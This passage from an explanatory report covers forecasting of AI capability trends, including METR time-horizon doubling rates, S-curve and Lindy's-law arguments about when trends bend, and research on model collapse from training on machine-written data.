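| 25 | 5 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.02% | 3% |

A forecaster who predicted only that the measure would be higher in 25 months would almost certainly be right, but one who named the month in which it would reach the target would probably be wrong by most of a year. The chance of being wrong about the direction, shown in the last column, never falls much below 1%, however far ahead the forecaster looks, because with only 24 months of history the apparent upward drift might have been luck.

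The volatility of 0.4 is invented but plausible. Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a curve to the relationship between improvement and volatility. For a drift of 0.2 doublings a month, the two fits give volatilities of about 0.5 and 0.3. This extrapolates well beyond their data, since the drift in the example is twice that of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology they studied, and their data are mostly costs, not test scores.

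Under their straight-line fit, a technology that improves by 10% a year would take 23 years on average to become ten times cheaper, with a standard deviation of 4.6 years. One that improves at a log rate of 0.5 a year would take 4.6 years, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The faster technology's date is less uncertain in years but more uncertain as a share of the wait (37% against 20%). For a fast-moving field like AI, an error range of a few months on a date several years away is suspiciously narrow.

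### What the formula leaves out for AI

AI's records are short, and their latest values are often the least reliable. The model treats every movement in the data as real progress, including measurement error. Suppose the latest score in the worked example is one doubling too high. The forecast then starts one doubling too high, and the estimated drift is too high by 1/24 of a doubling a month. At 25 months ahead, the two errors add up to about two doublings, so the forecast is about four times what it should be. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.6 doublings, so a one-doubling error in a score is quite possible in METR's data. Fitting a line through all the points reduces the influence of the last one, but the forecaster must then estimate separately how much of the scatter is measurement error and how much is lasting change.

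Measures also change over time. Farmer and Lafond faced this problem with television sets, which improved so much that the price of one set measured something different each decade. They thought better units would have made their forecasts more accurate. AI measures change much faster, as testers replace tasks and alter how they run the models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) criticizes forecasters who leave such choices unstated and then present a narrow confidence band as if it covered them. A forecaster can check how much these choices matter by repeating the forecast with other reasonable tests or scoring methods. If the forecast date moves by a year, the published range should be at least that wide, even if the formula gives a narrower one.

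Forecasters often fit AI trends only to models that set a record when they came out. This can bias the trend, since the highest score is more likely than the others to contain a lucky error. Suppose five models are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The best score will be about 0.6 doublings too high on average. A constant bias raises the level of the trend without changing its slope. But if the errors double in size, perhaps because the test is running out of hard tasks, the record will rise by another 0.6 doublings even if the models haven't improved. The true bias is probably smaller, because models that take the same test share some of their errors.

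The Step And Wait model also fits a series of records better than a random walk does, because a random walk can fall as well as rise. A forecaster who estimates volatility during a flat stretch will get a figure close to zero and far too narrow an error range.

Finally, the formula assumes that drift and volatility stay constant. Some of the 53 technologies changed pace, and the hindcast errors include the effects, so an allowance based on those errors covers changes of about the same size and frequency. Changes in AI's pace may be larger. The formula would give each of METR's three doubling times its own error range, but none of the ranges would allow for the chance that the forecaster had picked the wrong starting date. The hindcasts were more accurate with as much history as possible, but using more history helps only if the old pace is still a guide to the new one.

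## Testing whether the trend is about to bend

The error formula assumes that the average pace stays constant. To find out whether the pace is about to change, a forecaster can fit an S-curve and see where its inflection point falls, but this estimate is unreliable until growth has clearly slowed.

### Why the fitted ceiling depends on noise

The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has the formula

h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

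where C is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point and r is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the exponential term is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is almost an ordinary exponential. If that exponential would have reached x by today, the logistic has reached x/(1 + x/C). Call the percentage gap between the two the shortfall, s. Rearranging gives

C = h / s

The estimated ceiling is therefore today's score divided by the shortfall. The table uses a time horizon of five hours and an early doubling time of seven months.

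| Shortfall from the exponential | Implied ceiling | Time until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 hours | 39 months |
| 5% | 100 hours | 30 months |
| 10% | 50 hours | 22 months |
| 20% | 25 hours | 14 months |
| 50% | 10 hours | none |

METR's measurements are too uncertain to reveal most of these shortfalls. Suppose the exponential predicted 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is also METR's estimate. A true value of 170 minutes, the bottom of METR's interval, would imply a ceiling of about six hours, while anything above 320 would imply no ceiling. Earlier models add little information because their shortfalls would have been even smaller.

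A temporary slowdown can also look like a ceiling. On the tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had one of about five minutes in May 2024. At seven months per doubling, the horizon should have reached 14 minutes by then. If a ceiling had caused this 64% shortfall, it would have been less than eight minutes. But eighteen months later, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes.

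### An S-curve that put the inflection in the past

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged METR's claim that growth showed no sign of slowing. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before their preprint. The horizon was then a little over 100 minutes, so the curve's ceiling must have been about twice that, or three and a half hours.

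The result depends heavily on the choice of scale. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, so the models with the longest horizons largely determine the fit. A rough reconstruction of their curve puts GPT-4 at about 20 seconds, whereas METR had measured about five minutes. That miss adds no more to the squared error than a 3% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would. The same curve puts GPT-2 at less than a thousandth of a second instead of two seconds, which adds almost nothing to the squared error.

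On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate (the slope of the logarithm) is r(1 − h/C), which falls from the start and reaches half its early value at the inflection point. If the curve had reached that point by June 2025, the doubling time should have been twice as long as in the early years. Greenblatt's estimates instead show it shortening from around 210 days historically to 135 in 2025. A single logistic curve can fit the last few models or the whole series since 2019, but not both.

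### Progress as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, a language model's horizon equals its base ability, which comes mostly from pretraining, multiplied by a boost from training it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimated inflection points of November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for the reasoning boost.

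They proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which k technologies have equally spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and α, the gap between inflection points, is at least 2. Well before its inflection point, each factor grows like eˣ, so the product grows like e^(kx). Each factor that passes its inflection point stops contributing to growth. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from about three to two, then one, then zero. Between the first and last inflection points, the product is roughly

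exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

After the last one, it stays between 25% and 100% of its ceiling. The theorem shows how a series of technologies can keep total progress going after the early ones level off.

However, forecasters can't use the theorem to predict when progress will end, because the plateau begins after technology number k and the theorem takes k as given. If researchers keep finding new technologies, k keeps growing. Ge and colleagues recognized this, and said the answer depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

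The simplified version also can't produce an acceleration, because its percentage growth rate always falls. The model fitted to the data can accelerate, because reasoning enters it as 1 plus a growing term, which has little effect until it becomes large. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the part of the fitted model that would explain the faster progress of 2024 and 2025.

The fit itself is weak evidence. The typical error was about 5 minutes for the single S-curve, 14 for the product of S-curves and 18 for METR's exponential. These errors were all measured on the same data used to fit the curves, and measuring them in minutes put METR's curve at a disadvantage because METR had fitted logarithms. A version of the product model with exponentials instead of S-curves had a typical error of 54 minutes. METR's simple exponential is a special case of that version, with no boost from reasoning,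 so the version could have fitted the data at least as well as METR's curve did. Its larger error must come largely from the fitting method, not from the shape of the curve.

### What later models scored

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint appeared. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a post from a policy think tank, said that this effectively debunked the paper in real time. But METR didn't publish scores for the new models until two weeks later. It put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling of the single S-curve. Even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. Some of the difference comes from METR's newer tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

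In December 2025, before the preprint came out, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. That was already above the ceiling, but Opus 4.5 was not among the 15 models. The score alone could not have ruled out the ceiling, because its interval started at 110 minutes.

The product model took longer to fail. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time would have put the horizon at roughly six hours. In the model, base ability was then almost flat and reasoning was past its inflection point, so the horizon could double only about once more, to around 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

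Ge and colleagues had been more careful than some of their critics suggested. They said they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast, called continued exponential growth plausible, and asked for later data to be used to choose between the models. But their abstract went too far in saying the data do "not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons". The data in February could not rule out a coming plateau, but they were not good evidence that the inflection point had already passed.

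### How long a trend should last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander used the preprint as his main example of a common mistake. He agreed that every exponential must end, but pointed out that it need not end just when someone is analyzing it. The United Nations has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have done the same with the growth of solar power, but both trends mostly continued.

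Alexander thinks the best way to judge whether a trend is about to bend is to understand what drives it. An engineer who knows the limits of a ramjet can estimate its top speed. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, he suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from assuming that the forecaster has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is a years old will last at least t more years if that fraction is no more than a/(a + t), so

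chance of lasting t more years = a / (a + t)

Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. It had a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting two more years. Its chance of ending was 12.5% within one year, 22% within two and 50% within seven, so its median remaining life was seven years. Alexander calls this the average, but the average under this rule is infinite because a few trends could last an extremely long time.

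The rule works on average for random moments, but it can be badly wrong at a particular age. For example, it gives a seven-year-old a 22% chance of dying within two years. We know enough about human lifespans to reject that figure, and a forecaster who knows something about a technology should likewise adjust the rule's estimate.

One such check is Heninger's data on plateaus, which imply a risk of about 4% a year, or 8% over two years, little more than a third of Alexander's figure. If the risk is constant, Alexander's rule overstates it for trends younger than about 25 years and understates it for older ones. However, Heninger counted only plateaus of at least five years, while Alexander's rule covers any change in a trend, which should happen more often.

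The duration rule can also be checked against a trend that recently broke upward. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured models answering without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Data up to April 2026 gave a median forecast of seven minutes by 2028. By September 2026, Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, although few of the test's tasks were still too hard for it. The duration rule would have given a seven-year-old trend about a 6% chance of changing within those five months. One case can't refute that estimate, especially one that drew attention because the trend broke.

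The most serious problem is deciding when a trend began. If AI's trend began in 2017, a start date Alexander also considers, the chance that it will end within two years is 18%. If the relevant trend is the faster pace that began in 2024, it was only two years old in 2026, and the chance is 50%. Someone could reasonably believe both that AI will probably keep improving exponentially and that its current pace is as likely as not to change by 2028. The pace could also increase, since the rule doesn't predict the direction of the change.

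### Bends that went upward

In late 2024 many people argued that scaling had hit a wall, because larger pretraining runs seemed to be producing smaller gains. Ge and colleagues recall that before training for reasoning began, many researchers thought capabilities were leveling off. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In December it demonstrated o3, and Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the test results were well beyond what people had expected. Wildeford adds that the released version of o3 came later and was underwhelming by comparison.

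Claims that AI had hit a wall were partly right. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought that pretraining was delivering weaker returns than in the past, and that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. But people who inferred that AI as a whole would slow were mistaken, because they missed the source of progress that was replacing pretraining and was already in products on sale.

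Several measures suggest that progress has sped up since 2024. METR's doubling time for that period is less than half its figure for the whole period since 2019. Epoch AI also found faster progress on its combined index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes a further speedup on Anthropic's own index, though METR was uncertain about the cause.

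An apparent acceleration deserves the same suspicion as an apparent plateau. Part of the apparent acceleration since 2023 comes from METR's change of tasks, which cut the estimated doubling time for that period from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the scores of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of recent models, which made the trend line steeper. Some of the acceleration may also come from the scale itself. In 2023 and 2024, leading models passed through the range of two to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length.

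Between February and November 2025, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 320 minutes, doubling about every 3.7 months. The scale can't explain this rise, because all of it was above the range where difficulty is flat.

The slope also depends on where the fit starts. A fit that starts in 2024 begins just after the slow period between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so some of its steepness may reflect catching up. If catching up explained all of the steepness, horizons should have returned to the old trend line and stayed there. On that line, GPT-2's two-second horizon, doubling every 196 days, would have reached about ten hours by September 2026, a quarter of a working week.

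*METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets only while that share is small. The forecast is useful because others can check its proposed cause, but METR's November figures show no slowdown so far.

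### How the window moves the date

Comparing Greenblatt's three doubling times with what happened tests the choice of window. When he published them, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes. The dates in the table come from extending that horizon at each doubling time, and at the 170 days Greenblatt expected for the next two years.

| Basis for the pace | Doubling time | 40-hour horizon | 80-hour horizon |
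|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run history | 210 days | December 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2024 | 185 days | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| Greenblatt's forecast | 170 days | July 2027 | December 2027 |
| 2025 | 135 days | February 2027 | July 2027 |

Models reached about 40 hours in the fall of 2026, earlier than any of these dates. The date based on the shortest window was the closest. Greenblatt reasonably chose not to rely on that window, because the 2025 data were consistent with a one-time bump from o3 followed by a return to nearly the old pace. The bump turned out to be part of a longer acceleration.

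The forecast also started from too low a level. METR later raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, using its larger set of tasks. Starting from 214 minutes, a 135-day doubling time would have given November 2026, which was almost right. A forecaster who attributed the whole error to the pace would therefore overcorrect.

The choice between the recent and long-run pace matters less for nearby targets. Going from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about seven months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, and 13 at the long-run pace. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 20 months at the recent pace and 36 at the long-run pace.

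Published error ranges usually leave out the choice of starting date. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days since 2019 and 107 to 161 days since 2023, so each interval excludes the other's central estimate. These intervals show how much the result might change with different tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) instead resamples the models, which shows how much the result might change with different models, but it still takes the starting date as fixed.

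A forecaster can choose the window that suits the forecast's purpose. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the window from 2023 because it better matches the period in which people have used leading AI models for research. A forecaster can also test each window on past data. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits its trend only to models from before coding agents took off, then compares the predictions with later scores. A forecaster could repeat this from several past dates to see which window would have predicted best, although AI's short history allows few separate tests.

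Choosing the starting date by looking for the sharpest bend is riskier than fixing it in advance. If a forecaster tries ten dates, and each has a 5% chance of showing a false bend, the chance of finding at least one could be about 40%.

### What would count as a real bend

Even a large slowdown would take time to notice. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight, then after m months the horizon would be m/8 doublings below the old trend. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 1.2 doublings above the estimate, so with intervals like that, the old trend would take almost ten months to fall outside. With intervals like the one for Opus 4.6, it would take 20 months. The real wait might be shorter, because estimates for models that take the same tests share some of their errors. Still, *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and the plainly better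 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, overlap substantially.

A disappointing release or a few quiet months are therefore poor evidence of a bend. Better evidence would include:

- Several new models in a row, from more than one developer, miss a forecast in the same direction. The forecaster should have written down in advance what both the straight line and the bent one predicted.
- The percentage growth rate changes, and the change remains when the forecaster moves the starting date or drops any one model.
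- Measures with different tasks and scales change at about the same time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no AI measure has equal units, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat. A bend on one measure may come from its scale.
- A separate measurement shows a cause, such as slower growth in computing power or smaller gains from each of the main training methods.

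By these standards, the acceleration since 2024 is fairly well supported. It has lasted through many releases, it appears on more than one measure, and reinforcement learning is a plausible cause. The main evidence against it is the slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's in-house horizon, though that finding covers only a few months. The recent pace is the better starting point for forecasting benchmark results over the next year. The long-run pace also deserves substantial weight in forecasts several years out, because the recent pace has lasted only about two years.

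## How training on machine-written data degrades a model

Training data could cause a real slowdown in AI if new models learn from the output of old ones and model collapse results. Researchers agree that model collapse happens under some laboratory conditions, but they disagree about how closely those conditions resemble ordinary training and about what the term means.

### Two small calculations

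Suppose a rare word appears in one sentence in every 1,000. A developer collects 1,000 sentences and trains a model that reproduces their word frequencies exactly. The chance that the word is missing from the sample is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it is missing, the model never uses the word, and neither does any later model trained only on that model's output.

A word that survives the first round can still disappear later. If every generation learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one, the word has a 73% chance of being gone after five generations and an 84% chance after ten. Its average frequency doesn't change, though, because in the remaining 16% of cases it has become about six times as common. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that a single item eventually makes up all the data, and that each item's chance of being the last one left equals its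 share of the original sample.

The second calculation concerns measurements that follow a bell curve, such as people's heights. A model can learn the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because it is measured from the sample mean, which is closer to the sample values than the true mean is. With n measurements, the fitted variance averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or 99% for a sample of 100. If each generation draws 100 values from the previous fitted curve and fits a new one, the average variance after 100 generations is 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%.

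About half of all runs would keep less than 13% of the variance, while a few that keep much more raise the average to 37%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias and keeps the average at 100%, but the typical run still falls to about 36% because random changes multiply from one generation to the next. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%, not 100%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with the correction.

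This can take a very long time. The average variance halves in 69 generations with samples of 100, but in about 690,000 generations with samples of a million. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites two papers that concluded the loss of variance is too slow to be much of a practical concern. Larger samples help less with rare items. A sample of a million sentences would almost certainly include the one-in-1,000 word but would miss a one-in-a-million word 37% of the time.

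### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues distinguished two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output hardly resembles the original data and usually varies much less. They attributed collapse mainly to the sampling error in the calculations above, but also to models too simple to fit the data and training methods that fit it imperfectly.

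They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Then they split the articles into short blocks, had the model write a continuation of each block, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They continued to a ninth generation and repeated the experiment five times.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, equivalent to a rise in the scaling law's error L from about 3.0 to 3.3. The models were clearly worse, but still far better than OPT-125m before it saw any of the articles, when its perplexity was 115. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

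The generated text looked worse than one would expect from these numbers. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Discouraging repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original model. The experiment generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so each generation probably learned from less varied text than ordinary sampling would have produced.

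Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran similar tests on image generators, which they trained from scratch each time. They compared three arrangements:

- Each generation learned only from generated images. A model of human faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation, and both quality and variety fell within five generations. By the tenth generation, a model of handwritten digits was producing illegible ones.
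- Each generation learned from generated images and the same fixed set of real ones. Quality and variety still fell, but more slowly.
- Each generation also received new real images. With enough of them, quality and variety stopped falling.

Many image generators have a setting that makes pictures look better but more alike. When the researchers generated images with this setting, quality held up but variety fell even faster.

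In the third arrangement, the models settled at a level that did not depend on how good the first model was. This is evidence against the common view, repeated in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), that collapse is irreversible. A model trained only on a collapsed model's output can't recover what is missing, but new data from outside can restore it.

### Scaling laws that flatten

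Poor data could stop models from improving even if it doesn't make them worse. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out what a term for bad text might look like in a scaling law.

They started from the observation that in language and many other kinds of data, a few items are very common and a great many are rare. The frequency of the i-th most common item is roughly proportional to i^(−b), where b is greater than 1. Suppose a model's output includes only the k most common items. If a new model simply memorizes T examples of that output, its error on real data is, apart from constant factors,

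error ≈ T^−(1 − 1/b) + k^−(b − 1)

With b = 1.5 and k = 10,000, the second term is 0.01. The first term falls to 0.01 at a million training examples. After that, more examples help very little because the second term doesn't shrink and the missing items never appear in the training data.

This kind of cutoff can arise unintentionally. If the older model learned from a million real examples, most items beyond about the 10,000th would be too rare to appear in its training data. The second term also grows in proportion to the number of generations. After ten generations it would be about 0.1, and returning it to 0.01 would take 1,000 times as much data in every generation.

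Adding some real data eventually ends the plateau. If 1% of the examples are real, the model starts improving again at around 100 million examples. By then the mixture contains a million real examples, which would be enough to reach the same error on their own. The recovery is less sharp when a question has several possible answers, as in ordinary language.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on a small network that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. When the network trained on an earlier model's answers, its improvement tapered off, and it did not learn some skills that a network trained on clean data had learned. Experiments with Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, also supported the theory. Forecasters could have trouble recognizing this kind of failure, because a skill missing due to machine-written training data looks the same as one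 missing because the model is too small.

According to Shi and colleagues, Dohmatob's group also found that a small share of machine-written data can do harm. This might happen if, for example, 1% of the training sentences came from an old model that never uses the one-in-1,000 word. The new model would then learn a frequency of 0.99 in 1,000. The error is tiny, but more data from the same mixture would not remove it. Xie and Hu report that larger models can amplify the problem.

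### Replacing data and accumulating it

The theory in Shumailov's paper assumed that each generation learns only from the output of the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, called this "replace" and compared it with "accumulate", in which developers keep all the old data and add the new output. They thought accumulation was more realistic, since training sets have generally grown. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

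Researchers trained language models with nine to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation of models then wrote a new collection of the same size to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on the test stories rose with each generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. Larger training sets did not fully explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when trained on equally large sets containing only the models' stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the source data helps, but not that the data needs human authors.

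Accumulation also kept error roughly constant in a model of molecular shapes, but error still rose slowly in a model of faces. The faces it generated continued to differ in major features such as gender but no longer showed details such as glasses.

To explain these results, Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended an earlier analysis of linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Each generation fits the line to noisy data, then produces new data from the line with fresh noise. If c is the expected error of a model trained only on the original data, then after n generations

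error when replacing = c × n

error when accumulating = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the full effect of each round of noise passes to the next generation, so the errors add up. If the data accumulates instead, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the line 1/i as far. Because the error is a squared distance, the batch adds 1/i² as much error.

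The sum never reaches 1.65, however many terms it has. The first ten terms add up to just under 1.5498. Each later term, 1/i², is smaller than 1/((i − 1) × i), which equals 1/(i − 1) − 1/i. The terms from the 11th onwards therefore add up to less than

(1/10 − 1/11) + (1/11 − 1/12) + (1/12 − 1/13) + …

Everything after the 1/10 cancels, so the total is less than 1.5498 + 0.1, or 1.6498. The exact limit is π²/6, about 1.645.

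The table gives the error as a multiple of c. In the middle column, developers discard the old data but generate a new sample whose size grows in proportion to the generation number.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with growing samples | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Increasing the number of samples fast enough from one generation to the next can also prevent collapse. Ott (2025) proved in *Context Collapse* that, for two simple kinds of model, collapse is practically certain unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data. In an example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), where each fit has a small systematic error, the number of samples has to grow faster than the square of the generation number.

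The bell curve also keeps much more of its variance when developers add generated data to the existing data instead of replacing it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that if the process starts with 100 real measurements, the average variance never falls below 98% of the original, however much generated data developers add. Replacing the data each generation left 37% of the variance after 100 generations.

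Still, the last column of the table never falls below 1. A developer who used only the original data would have a slightly better model. The theorem rules out unlimited growth in error in this setting, but it gives no reason to expect progress. Someone forecasting the pace of AI also needs to know whether errors will keep falling.

### Several meanings of collapse

In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that researchers were using the word "collapse" in several incompatible senses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, including Schaeffer, had already listed four: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniformly random, and flaws that grow stronger with each generation. Schaeffer had earlier raised a similar problem about new AI skills, arguing that their apparent suddenness depended on how researchers scored them.

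How a paper defines failure can reverse its conclusion. Alemohammad and colleagues said a series of models had gone wrong if its expected distance from the real data kept growing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said this only if the error grew without limit. The errors in the last column of the table always grow but never reach 1.65, so they meet the first definition but not the second.

This may explain part of an apparent contradiction between the two papers. In the second arrangement for faces, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real photographs and let the pool of generated ones grow, much as in accumulation, and quality still declined. But they tracked quality for only a few generations, so their results can't show whether the decline would have leveled off.

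Other researchers use "collapse" to mean that scaling laws flatten. Models can collapse in this sense without getting worse from one generation to the next. This meaning is probably the most relevant to forecasts of pace, because developers can return to an earlier model if a new one is worse, but doing so doesn't restore a faster rate of improvement.

Shi and colleagues found another kind of failure in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They started with 32,768 small photographs. Early generations of the models produced new images, but within several generations the models could only copy images from their training sets. The models' originality correlated strongly with the variety of the training images, measured by how far each image was from its nearest neighbor (a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale), and much less with their variance. A researcher who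 tracked only the variance could have missed the failure.

### How much outside data is enough

Several results from 2026 concern training loops that receive some outside data. The best known, published by Jangjoo and colleagues in *Physical Review Letters*, concerns exponential families, a large class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. They proved that such a model always collapses when it learns by maximum likelihood from only its own output. Adding a single outside data point in each round can prevent this, however much data the model generates.

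A coin shows why one point can matter so much. If a sample happens to contain only heads, a model trained on it will never produce tails, and neither will later models trained on its output. If each round also includes one outside toss, that toss will eventually come up tails, and the next model will be able to produce tails again. The researchers confirmed the effect in simulations of a simple model of magnetism, with 50 generated samples and one outside point in each of ten million rounds.

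But a model that escapes the trap can still be inaccurate. For a fair coin with one outside toss per round, the researchers' formula implies that the model's long-run estimate of the chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. With 100 outside tosses per round, the estimate would usually be within about seven percentage points of the correct 50%. The number of generated tosses doesn't matter as long as it is large.

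*Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), the announcement from Roudi's university, King's College London, describes one data point as enough to prevent collapse "in all cases". The preprint qualifies this claim, saying that the effect depends on the model and the outside data. The university also reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple neural networks, but the team has yet to test the idea on larger, more complex models.

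Turgeman and Tirer found an exact condition for a bell curve whose data accumulate. Each new batch mixes real and generated values, and the model can't tell them apart. If all the batches are the same size and a fraction rₜ of batch t is real, the model approaches the true curve only if the sum

r₁/1 + r₂/2 + r₃/3 + …

grows without limit. Any constant share meets this condition, even 1%, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no upper limit. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. If it falls as 1/√t, however, the sum stays below 2.62 and some error remains forever, although the total amount of real data is unlimited.

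Improvement can be very slow even when the condition is met. If more than half of each batch is generated, the squared error in the estimated mean eventually falls in proportion to t^(−2r), where t is the number of batches and r is the constant share of real data. With 10% real data, halving the squared error would take 32 times as many batches. With 1%, it would take about a million billion times as many, so improvement would in effect have stopped. If a filter could pick out the real 1%, a model trained on those values alone would need only twice as many batches to halve the error. Turgeman and Tirer therefore see their result as a reason to keep working on ways to detect generated data.

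Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied image generators that learn from a mixture of new real data and the latest model's output, without keeping older data. If the new data make up a share α of the total, an error from m generations ago shrinks by a factor of (1 − α)^(2m). Assuming that each generation adds the same error, the total levels off at 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that amount:

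| New real data | Old error that remains after one generation | Eventual total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 50 times |
| 10% | 81% | 5.3 times |
| 50% | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 1% | 1.01 times |

These figures leave out constant factors and apply only while errors are small. They fit Khelifa and colleagues' results from 20 generations on simulated data. With 10% new data, the output became increasingly scattered; with 50%, it spread moderately; and with 90%, it remained stable.

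### Choosing which outputs to keep

Before training on a model's outputs, developers can discard or correct the bad ones. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) studies corrections by people or by programs with expert knowledge. In coding and mathematics, software can check whether an answer is right, so the output provides new information instead of just repeating the old.

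Selecting generated data poorly can be worse than not selecting at all. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) considered a hospital that keeps only generated records that resemble its own patients. The records it keeps may look realistic, but it throws out accurate records of unfamiliar kinds of patients. They proved that for a bell curve, repeatedly selecting the values closest to a fixed target eventually reduces the variance to zero, even when all the old data stay in the training set.

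Suppose the target is the middle of the curve and, in each round, the developer keeps only the half of the generated values closest to it. Those values have about 14% of the variance of the curve they came from. With large samples, the accumulated data would have only about 2% of the original variance after 100 rounds, compared with almost all of it without selection.

Choosing the most probable outputs has a similar effect. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that when models sample at low temperature, a setting that favors likely outputs, a single output eventually makes up almost all the data. The result still holds if each training round adds a limited amount of outside data. A little outside data can therefore protect a model from random losses but may not prevent the effects of a consistent bias.

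### The assumptions behind the disagreement

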